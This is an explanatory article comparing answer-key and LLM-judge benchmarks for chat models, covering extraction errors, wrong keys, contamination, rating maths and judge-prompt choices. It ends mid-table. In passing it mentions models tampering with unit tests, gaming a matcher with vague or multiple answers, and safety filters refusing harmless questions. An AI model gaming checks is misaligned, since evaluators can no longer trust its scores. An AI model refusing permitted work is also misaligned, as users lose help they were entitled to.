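# Ground-truth and LLM-judged benchmarks for chat models: how each can mislead and why evaluations combine them

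## What are the two ways of scoring a chat model's answers?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. Developers and researchers compare chat models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring a model's responses, and two kinds of rule are common. In the first, the benchmark's makers decide the correct answer to each prompt in advance, and a response earns credit if it agrees with that answer. In the second, another language model judges the quality of each response, either by giving it a mark, such as seven out of ten, or by choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

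The ground truth, or answer key, is the set of answers settled beforehand. For a programming task, the key is usually a set of tests that the submitted code has to pass. A judge model, or LLM (large language model) judge, is a model that gives an opinion on a chat model's answers.

Developers also use versions of both kinds of scoring to train chat models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which lets it continue a passage but leaves it a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers, and developers then often train it further on a measure of how good its responses are. That measure may come from a second model that grades the responses or from a function that compares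 them with the true answer. A common variant, preference optimisation, uses pairs of responses and trains the model to produce more of the preferred kind.

### One question scored both ways

One sample question in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100. The answer is 76, because both ends count. Suppose one model replies "76" and stops. A second model opens with a friendly sentence, sets out a method under a heading, subtracts 25 from 100, and gives the incorrect answer 75 in bold.

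The first reply scores 1 against the key and the second scores 0, however polished they are. A judge model that has to pick the better reply without the key may choose the second, because it shows its working, looks more helpful and contains a mistake that is easy to miss. A current model would very probably catch this mistake, but judge models can still miss errors. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers to each question in two orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. In one case the problem was elementary and GPT-4 could solve it when asked separately, but the answers it was judging had misled it.

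The heading, friendly tone and bold type in the second reply are possible confounds, meaning things other than the quality being measured that systematically change the score. Scoring with an answer key also has confounds. For instance, a marking program may miss a correct answer because the model wrote "seventy-six" instead of "76".

### Why neither method covers everything

Judge models are needed because most requests to an assistant don't resemble the question about the list. A runner might ask ChatGPT for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, which are the same whoever asks, or for a training plan suited to her goals and fitness. Chatterji and colleagues use this pair of requests to distinguish two of the largest categories of use, which they call seeking information and practical guidance. An answer key can include the qualifying times but not the training plan, because many different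 plans would be good and the best one depends on the runner.

According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance makes up about 29% of interactions, and seeking information and writing about 24% each. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two thirds of writing requests ask only for changes to a text that the user supplies, but even these have no single right answer. The categories do not map exactly onto the two scoring methods, since practical guidance includes tutoring, and a pupil's algebra problem has a correct solution. Still, a benchmark made up entirely of questions with an answer key probably leaves out most of what people do with these systems.

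A second count supports this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sorted requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, into 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 closed ones, so about three in four were open-ended. That proportion is a rough guide at best, because the researchers were looking for open-ended requests and filtered the conversations first. But the closed group included well-scoped writing tasks, for which an answer key would also be hard to write.

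Questions that can't be checked against a known answer include more than matters of taste. The annotation rules in *WildSEEK* (2026), a study of information-seeking requests, separate queries whose answers an authoritative source can confirm from all others. The others form a broad analytical class, which includes advice and value judgments but also instructions, comparisons and predictions. A prediction does turn out right or wrong, but too late to be used in scoring the benchmark.

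A judge model can give an opinion on any of these requests, but it cannot prove that the opinion is correct. An exchange near the start of Zheng and colleagues' paper illustrates the trouble with both methods. They gave two models a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply if the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, buys bonds. One model was LLaMA-13B, which had only been pre-trained, and the other was Vicuna-13B, which they had made from LLaMA-13B by post-training it on conversations. Both correctly answered that the money supply increases, so an answer key could not have separated them. The next message asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated, with small variations, that the money supply increases, while Vicuna-13B wrote three readable paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment.

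GPT-4, as judge, preferred Vicuna-13B's reply, as almost any reader would. But it also described the reply as accurate, although the first of the three paragraphs wrongly states that mortgage and credit card rates may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Such purchases normally push interest rates down.

### From answer keys to judges, and then to both

Answer keys came first, and for a long time they were the obvious choice because marking against them takes little effort and anyone can repeat it. The best-known example is MMLU, a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free sources such as practice exams. Random guessing gets 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 43.9%,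 and the researchers estimated that experts would get about 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues explained that they used multiple choice because it is simple to mark. Others had suggested evaluating text that the model writes itself, but such text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. This was a reasonable choice in 2020, when few people were holding conversations with language models.

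In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues observed that users strongly preferred post-trained models, although these scored almost the same as their base models on benchmarks such as MMLU. In their results, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0% on MMLU and a smaller, post-trained Vicuna model scored 47.1%. When GPT-4 marked the two models' replies to open-ended questions out of ten, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and the Vicuna model averaged 6.00.

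Those open-ended questions formed a new benchmark, MT-Bench. It has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. No answer key could list every acceptable post. Zheng and colleagues defended using a judge model by pointing out that GPT-4 agreed with human raters in more than 80% of cases, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. That is evidence that the judge's scores reflect people's preferences, but not that they reflect whether an answer is true.

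AlpacaEval appeared in the same year. It uses pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two responses to one prompt and decides which is better. One response always comes from a fixed baseline model, and the tested model's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. *RainbowPO* (2024), a later paper on preference optimisation, describes the procedure as fast and cheap, and reports that its makers validated it against 20,000 human annotations.

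Zheng and colleagues recommended using judged benchmarks alongside keyed ones rather than in place of them, and other researchers have done so. *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) is a fairly typical example. To find out which collection of chat transcripts worked best for post-training, Feuer and Hegde trained a small model on different collections and tested the results on nine benchmarks. These included MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which use judges, and several tests with answer keys, including a successor to MMLU. They said they used both kinds to balance the confounds of each method against those of the other.

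### Chatbot Arena

Judge models stand in for human opinion, and the largest public source of human opinion about chat models is Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, a research collaboration between several universities, opened the website in the spring of 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models labelled "Model A" and "Model B". Visitors can send as many further messages as they like, then press a button to vote for one model, call a tie or reject both answers as bad. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so that a model's reputation cannot sway the voter.

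The site turns the votes into a ranking with a statistical model from 1952. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that each chat model receives a number, its Bradley-Terry coefficient. If model A has the coefficient a and model B has b, the estimated probability that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The probability that model A wins is one half when the two coefficients are equal and about 73% when A's is higher by 1. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every coefficient changes nothing. The site picks the coefficients that best fit all the votes. A high place on the list therefore means that voters prefer the model to its rivals. It doesn't measure how many of the model's answers were true, and visitors who ask about something unfamiliar often can't check.

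Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes in January 2024 on the site that has called itself Arena since January 2026. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, put the total at over three million in April 2025, and Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, put it at more than 82 million in mid-2026 in *$100M in eight months*. Arena says it began as a PhD experiment at UC Berkeley, but it is now also a business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported annualised revenue of 100 million dollars from a service that sells performance analyses to companies, including model developers. Some of the firms whose models the public ranks are therefore potential customers of the firm that publishes the ranking.

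### Between a key and an opinion

Many evaluations fall between checking a multiple-choice letter against an answer key and asking a judge for its impression of the answer. Sorting them by whether a language model does the grading would misclassify several of them.

The question about the list can also be asked without the four options. The reference answer is still 76, but a model might write that the list "contains seventy-six numbers, counting both ends". A program that looks for the digits would mark this wrong. Many benchmarks therefore use a matcher, a language model that compares the response with the reference and outputs only whether they agree. The matcher can misread a response, but it isn't used to work out how many numbers the list contains. The benchmark's makers set that answer, so this method still counts as scoring against an answer key.

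Reference-guided grading, which Zheng and colleagues tried on their ten mathematics questions, looks similar but relies a little more on the judge. They showed GPT-4 a worked solution next to the responses, and the number of wrong answers it accepted fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. But GPT-4 had written the solution itself, without seeing the responses, so the solution worked as an answer key only where GPT-4 had got the mathematics right. If a person had verified the solutions first, the same prompt would have been close to ordinary marking.

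A judge that follows an expert's rubric, a written list of criteria, is further along still. For a question about chest pain, a physician might write that a good response tells the user to call an ambulance and explains the danger without causing panic. The expert has then fixed part of what counts as correct before any model answers. Checking whether a response mentions an ambulance is nearly a matter of matching, but the judge has to decide whether it avoids causing panic. A single rubric can contain both kinds of item, and its score is less firm when more of them depend on the judge's opinion.

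At the far end, the judge has no reference and no detailed criteria, as with the blog post about Hawaii. Chatbot Arena, where people do all the judging, belongs there too. Their votes are opinions just as a judge model's are, because nobody decided beforehand what a correct answer would be.

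## How is an answer marked against a key, and what can distort the score?

A benchmark's software sends each question to the model, saves the response, finds the final answer in it and compares that answer with the key. The score is the share of questions on which the two agree. Errors can enter at every step, and some are large enough to change which model scores higher.

### From prompt to mark

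Because a program has to read the response, the benchmark's makers usually include an instruction in the prompt about how to end the response, for example with the words "Final answer:" and then the answer. Current models often write several paragraphs of working first.

The next step is to extract the final answer from that text, commonly with a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists a typical set for multiple-choice questions. The program looks first for "answer" followed by a letter, then a letter after a tick mark, then "the answer is" followed by a letter, and then a letter on its own at the end or start of a line. If none of these match, it takes the last letter that follows "answer" or "correct" anywhere in the response. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, also extracts an answer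 from the response, and its answer takes precedence over the one found by pattern matching.

If the extracted answer is a letter or a whole number, the software can require it to match the key exactly. Exact matching treats "76" and "76.0" as different, so mathematics benchmarks often use software that tests whether two expressions have the same value. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, avoids extraction by requiring the model to submit a short Python function that returns the answer, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains. A model that submits nothing gets no point.

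For programming tasks, the key is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the submitted code and checks what it does. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks at a computer's command line, a task counts as solved only if every test passes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the tests run in a separate environment from the one the model worked in, which makes it harder for the model to tamper with them.

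Some instructions need no reference answer because a few lines of code can check whether a response follows them. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, has about 500 prompts with instructions of this kind, such as to write more than 400 words, to use a keyword at least three times or to avoid commas. Artificial Analysis runs IFBench, a newer benchmark of the same type with 294 prompts.

A matcher marks every other question that has a reference answer. The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

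### Correct answers that the software misses

Suppose that model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 830. The extractor fails to recognise 2% of A's correct answers and 8% of B's, perhaps because B tends to end with a full sentence. The scores are then

A: 800 × 0.98 = 784

B: 830 × 0.92 ≈ 764.

B is the better model but ranks second. If the extractor had missed 5% of both models' correct answers, the scores would have been 760 for A and about 789 for B, which are too low but in the right order. The ranking is wrong because the miss rates differ. With A's rate at 2%, B falls behind once its rate exceeds about 5.5%. A longer benchmark wouldn't help, because more questions reduce only the chance error in each score, and the extractor would still miss B's correct answers at the same rate.

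Some real gaps are much larger than those in this example. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 models on 15 benchmarks and asked each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. They marked the responses once with regular expressions and simple comparison rules, and again with a matcher. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B scored 23.8 percentage points lower with the rules than with the matcher, and ranked about 18 places lower. Almost all of the loss came from responses where the program found the final line but its text did not exactly match the key. Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model, lost no points and rose about six places.

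On open-ended mathematics questions, over 60% of Llama-3 70B's responses broke the required format, and its score fell by 30.4 points. When the task was to find an answer in a passage of text, the larger Gemma-3 models followed the format almost perfectly but still lost about 28 to 31 points, often because they wrote more than the reference answer contained.

Trivial formatting details can cause marking errors. In *ABCD* (2026), the first pattern worked on more than 95% of most models' responses but on only about 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a program for marking school mathematics problems in several languages. The program treats every full stop in a number as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it reads "1.000", the German way of writing one thousand, as 1.

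Benchmark makers also have to decide how to score a response when they can't find an answer in it. *Promptception* (2025) counts such responses as wrong, while *ABCD* picks an option at random, which would earn a point one time in ten on a question with ten options. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) defends counting them as wrong because a model that ignores the required format has partly failed to follow instructions. That is reasonable if the score is meant to cover instruction following. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues object that format should not affect a score for knowledge or mathematics, which is a fair point because readers will assume that a mathematics score measures mathematics.

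The usual remedy is a matcher. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues collected 3,212 labels from 11 people on a sample of responses, and their matcher agreed with 97.5% of the labels. They also trained a very small model to do the same job. It agreed with the large matcher's verdicts 98.5% of the time on MMLU, compared with 88.1% for regular expressions, but only about 88% to 91% of the time on questions about a passage.

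Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured agreement with Scott's π, which like Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On hard mathematics problems, where software can verify the answers, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 out of 1. Matching an answer to a key is far easier than solving the problem.

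Matchers still make mistakes, and audits tend to look for only one kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the matcher for a benchmark of easy questions. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct. The review did not cover answers that Gemini had accepted, so it gives no estimate of how often a wrong answer earned a point. A model might also exploit a matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a check.

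### Keys that are wrong

A model can lose a point for being right. One question in HLE concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes the next piece of text, t, and a target model accepts it with probability

min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t)).

The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model is used in both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The answer in the key was less than 1, because its author had confused the algorithm's behavior with the effect of small rounding differences in the hardware.

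Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, found this error when they audited all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up almost three quarters of the total, but not all of them had wrong keys. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, and an uncertain key may be correct.

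The effect on scores was still large. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% and Gemini 3 Pro from 40.4% to 48.2%. The models ranked in the same order on the full set, but the gap between these two shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and overtook Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 19.0% to 48.9%.

Part of that gain may come from the audit method. The auditors had several leading models attempt each question eight times and treated disagreement with the key as a sign that the key might be wrong. This method was less likely to catch a wrong key when the models gave the same wrong answer, so the corrected set may slightly overstate their accuracy.

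Expert review before release doesn't catch every error. Epoch AI had mathematicians check every FrontierMath problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve take nearly as long to check, so the keys to the hardest benchmarks deserve the least trust.

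An easier check is to look at questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed each multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. The method misses any wrong key that two or more models' answers match.

HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing HLE-Diamond scores with its earlier HLE results, which cover 2,158 text-only questions. When a key is improved, older models therefore have to be retested before their scores can be compared with new ones.

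### Questions that the model has already seen

A published benchmark can easily end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat an answer that it could not have worked out. This is called contamination. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of all the questions, it scores 64%. Its responses may not reveal that the extra four points come from memorisation, and outsiders usually cannot search the training data.

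A developer's access to a benchmark can raise the same worry. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. This does not show that OpenAI trained a model on them. The 50 held-out questions provide a check, because a much higher score on the other 250 would be suspicious.

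Many benchmarks keep most of their questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts, and Epoch AI has made only twelve FrontierMath problems public. When Artificial Analysis revised its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, it dropped the 600 questions it had published earlier. However, this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the hidden answers for errors.

The alternative is to keep writing new questions. LiveBench, which began in 2024, regularly adds questions based on recent material such as mathematics competitions and news articles, and scores them all against a key. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams. A model can't have memorised an exam that took place after its training ended, but each new batch can introduce errors. The software used to build *JFinBench* mistook numbered conditions within some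 questions for answer options and copied "continued on the next page" into the text of others, so people had to check the results. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes progress difficult to track.

### Options that give the answer away

Suppose the question about the list from 25 to 100 offers the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. A model that can't count the list can still rule out 22 and 23 as far too small, and a guess between the other two is right half the time. The options also help a model that has made a mistake. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually solve the problem first, then try again if their result is not among the options.

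A model can sometimes pick the correct option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this and tested it on items outside its training set. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, where guessing gets 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and these seem to differ from the correct ones in ways that a model can learn. On a revised version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question, Qwen3-4B scored 83%.

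These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it ordinary models use. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question may not need such clues.

Removing the options and using a matcher gives more direct evidence. On the mathematics problems, agreement between multiple-choice results and verified free-form answers was low (π = 0.26), and in 85% of the disagreements the model picked the correct option but could not produce the answer unaided. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20% and the best model reached 60%. GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fell.

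Removing the options doesn't work for every question, because many make sense only with the options and others have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions.

### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark stops being informative when nearly every model gets nearly everything right. Models now exceed 90% on MMLU, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Wrong keys matter more when scores are this high. If 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97%, and a model that scores 98% must have matched some of the errors.

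One response is to ask harder questions, as HLE does. Artificial Analysis made CritPt, a physics benchmark, harder by dropping the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Harder questions spread the models' scores out again for a while, but their keys are more difficult to verify.

*Humanity's First Exam* asks easy questions repeatedly. A typical question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and ran each prompt six times. On single tries, the best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right on four runs each, which takes 16 correct answers in total. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra,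 reached 92.4%.

For a prompt that the model gets right on c of its six runs, the chance that four runs picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. This equals 1 if all six runs are correct, but only 5/15, or one third, if five are. The family's score is the product of the figures for its four prompts. A model that fails once in a family's 24 runs therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% and a consistency score of 33%.

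The consistency score is strict by design, and some of the spread between models arises because it magnifies differences in single-try accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 on consistency. The score also depends on how errors are distributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random across all prompts, its 97.8% accuracy would give a consistency score of about 70%. Its actual score is much higher because its failures are concentrated in a few prompts.

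The study by Kelly and colleagues shows that two models a point or two apart on a nearly solved benchmark can differ a good deal in how far a user can rely on them. It doesn't show how often models fail at everyday requests, because a prompt was kept only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. Individual raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original prompts correctly.

### Wording and settings

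The same study shows how much a score depends on the way the test is run. With many models, the tester can choose how much reasoning the model does before answering. The table gives the results of two OpenAI models at low reasoning effort and at the highest effort tested.

| Model | Single try, low | Single try, highest | Consistency, low | Consistency, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 96.8% | 80.9% | 83.4% |
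| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.9% | 97.8% | 74.3% | 92.4% |

The newer model is ahead at the highest effort setting but behind at the low one. That reversal is uncertain because the margins of error are wide, at six or seven points for the low-effort consistency scores. But the setting clearly affects the results, since changing it moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's single-try score from 79.3% to 91.7%.

Wording can matter as much. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three versions together accounted for 11. Reviewers had checked that all four versions followed the same logic and had clear answers. A benchmark that included only the difficult version would have made these models look much less capable.

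Testers must also decide how to score responses that contain no answer. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's responses, and Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures because the questions were harmless. Without the blocks, the model's consistency score would have been up to 4.4 points higher. Artificial Analysis grades models that can't accept images on all 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions, although 272 include an image. Such a model can hardly score much above 73%, however well it reasons.

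Testers can reduce these problems by publishing their settings, using the same ones for every model and including several versions of each question. But the same setting is not always equivalent across models, because each company defines its own effort levels. Benchmarks also usually send questions to the model through a programming interface, while most people use a chatbot's website or app. Scores do not reliably carry over from one to the other, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*.

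### Qualities that no key can check

Even a key with no errors covers only what its makers can check. A response can meet IFEval's requirement of more than 400 words without containing a sensible sentence. A model can reach HLE's reference answer through faulty reasoning and still be marked correct. FrontierMath requires answers that a Python function can return, which excludes problems whose solution is a proof.

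The restriction also affects which subjects a benchmark covers. When Chandak and colleagues discarded questions without a single clear answer, a larger share of the remaining questions were in science and mathematics. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could settle what was correct. Of the humanities and social science questions that had failed their first check, they could confirm the answers to fewer than 30%, and most of the others remained uncertain.

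Some benchmarks now add a rubric to the key. In FrontierCode 2.0, models change real open-source software, and the benchmark is meant to measure whether the software's maintainers would accept the change. Tests can establish that the code works, but it is harder to test whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project, so a judge model, GPT-6 Luna, also grades each change against the rubric.

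## How does a judge model turn responses into a score?

A judge model is usually an ordinary chat model. It receives a prompt containing instructions, a user's question and one or more responses, and writes a short assessment that ends in a verdict. Software extracts the verdict and combines it with hundreds of others into a score. The benchmark's makers choose the judge, the instructions and the way of combining verdicts, and each can change which model ranks higher.

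### Marks, comparisons and rubrics

In single grading, which MT-Bench uses, the judge marks one response at a time, and the tested model's score is its average mark. Testing another model requires marking only that model's responses, so the amount of judging grows slowly.

The drawback is that good responses tend to get nearly the same mark. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 29 pairs of responses from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten. The researchers deliberately picked closely matched pairs, but a benchmark that compares leading models usually has to separate closely matched responses too. Zheng and colleagues also expected marks to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

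Pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two responses or can often call a tie, makes small differences easier to detect, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Twenty models form 190 pairs. AlpacaEval avoids this by comparing each model only with the baseline, on about 800 prompts, and its current version also corrects the win rate for response length. A judge may give one response a higher score and still prefer the other when it sees them side by side, so *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) separately tests whether a judge is consistent between the two formats. Researchers use judge models because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Repeating that study's tests with human experts, on 9,750 pairs drawn from 650 questions with six answers each, would cost about 82,000 dollars and take 100 days.

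Rubric grading splits the judgment into smaller decisions. Medical experts wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy, and carries positive or negative points. The grader decides only whether the response meets each criterion.

For the question about chest pain, a rubric might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining the danger calmly, and −8 for suggesting a wait until morning. A response that recommends an ambulance but causes panic earns 10 of the 15 available points, or 67%. If it also suggests waiting until morning, it earns 2 points, or 13%. Experts set these weights in advance, whereas a judge without a rubric has to weigh the faults anew for each response.

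### Arena-Hard-Auto step by step

Arena-Hard-Auto is a pairwise benchmark from several of the researchers behind Chatbot Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it from 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into that site. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, including specificity, complexity and a need for specialist knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics that averaged below five. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, for a total of 500.

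The model being tested answers all 500 prompts. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, receives each response alongside a baseline response from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge is instructed to write its own answer first, then compare both responses with it, correct any mistakes and consider how helpful, relevant and concise each response is. It then gives one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, the two are tied, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. The judge repeats each comparison with the responses in the opposite order, so each model receives 1,000 verdicts. In 2024, this cost about $20 per model.

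The software fits a Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena also applies to human votes, and converts the result into an estimated win rate against the baseline. The baseline scores exactly 50%. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.3% and the smallest Llama 2 model scored 4.6%.

One detail of this step matters a good deal. A "significantly better" verdict counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Suppose a model wins 60 comparisons slightly and loses 40 heavily. Its plain win rate is 60%, but its weighted win rate is

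60 / (60 + 3 × 40) = 33%.

The model is better than the baseline by one count and clearly worse by the other. Heavy losses should arguably count for more, because a user may care more about one useless answer than about several slightly better ones. But the factor of three is a choice, and a different factor could change the ranking.

### From win rates to ratings

In a Bradley-Terry model, the probability p that model A's response beats model B's depends only on the difference between their coefficients, a and b. Solving the formula for that difference gives

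a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which statisticians call the log-odds of winning. A model that wins 75% of its comparisons wins three for every one it loses, so its coefficient is ln 3, or about 1.10, above its opponent's. Many leaderboards use the Elo scale, which comes from chess and multiplies the log-odds by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7. On that scale, a 75% win rate is a lead of about 191 points.

When win rates are converted to Elo ratings, the same change in win rate is worth more points near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% is worth about 7 Elo points, while going from 97% to 98% is worth about 72. In a test with 1,000 verdicts, each step is ten verdicts. If the baseline is so weak that every model almost always beats it, a few verdicts can produce a large gap in the ratings.

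When every comparison involves the baseline, the fit adds little. Without ties or weights, each model's coefficient is the log-odds of its win rate, so both give the same ranking. But the fit assumes that all models can be placed on a single scale from weak to strong. A judge might prefer A to the baseline, the baseline to B, and B to A. A benchmark that never compares A with B would not reveal this cycle.

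### Choices that change the score

Li and colleagues tested how much a benchmark's ranking depends on the judge. They used four judge models with the same prompts and baseline, and compared each judge's ranking of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. Claude 3 Opus was one of the strongest models of its time, so a capable model does not necessarily rank others as people do.

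The choice of prompts had an effect of similar size. When two random sets of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts replaced the selected ones, the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and 0.73. Easy prompts seldom separate good models. However, the seven qualities used to select prompts favour technical problems, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model handles a request for advice or a poem.

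The judge's instructions vary too. For *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues reran Arena-Hard-Auto with their own prompt, which forbids the judge to write its own answer, lists five criteria and recommends a tie when in doubt. When they had the judge score the criteria one at a time instead of all together, the scores changed considerably but the models' ranking stayed much the same. Scores from two versions of a judge's prompt may therefore not be comparable, even if both give the same ranking.

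Software also has to do something when it can't find a verdict in the judge's text. Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference" in such cases. With GPT-4o-mini as judge this happened in fewer than 0.1% of criterion scores, but with DeepSeek-R1-32B, a small open reasoning model, it happened in 8% to 40%, depending on the set-up. If a model would win 80% of readable comparisons and 40% of verdicts become ties worth half a win, its win rate drops to

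0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%.

Like marking software's failure to recognize some correct answers, this can change the models' ranking if it happens more often for some models than for others.

### Verdicts that the criteria leave unexplained

A rubric suggests that the overall verdict follows from the criteria. Feuer and colleagues tested whether it does. Their judges compared each response with the baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-point scale, and then gave an overall verdict on the same scale. The researchers tried to predict the overall verdict from the five scores:

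overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error.

They chose the weights b that fitted best, and also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The share of variance left unexplained is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared differences between each verdict and the average verdict. It is 0% if the five scores determine the verdict and 100% if they don't help predict it.

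| Judge | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
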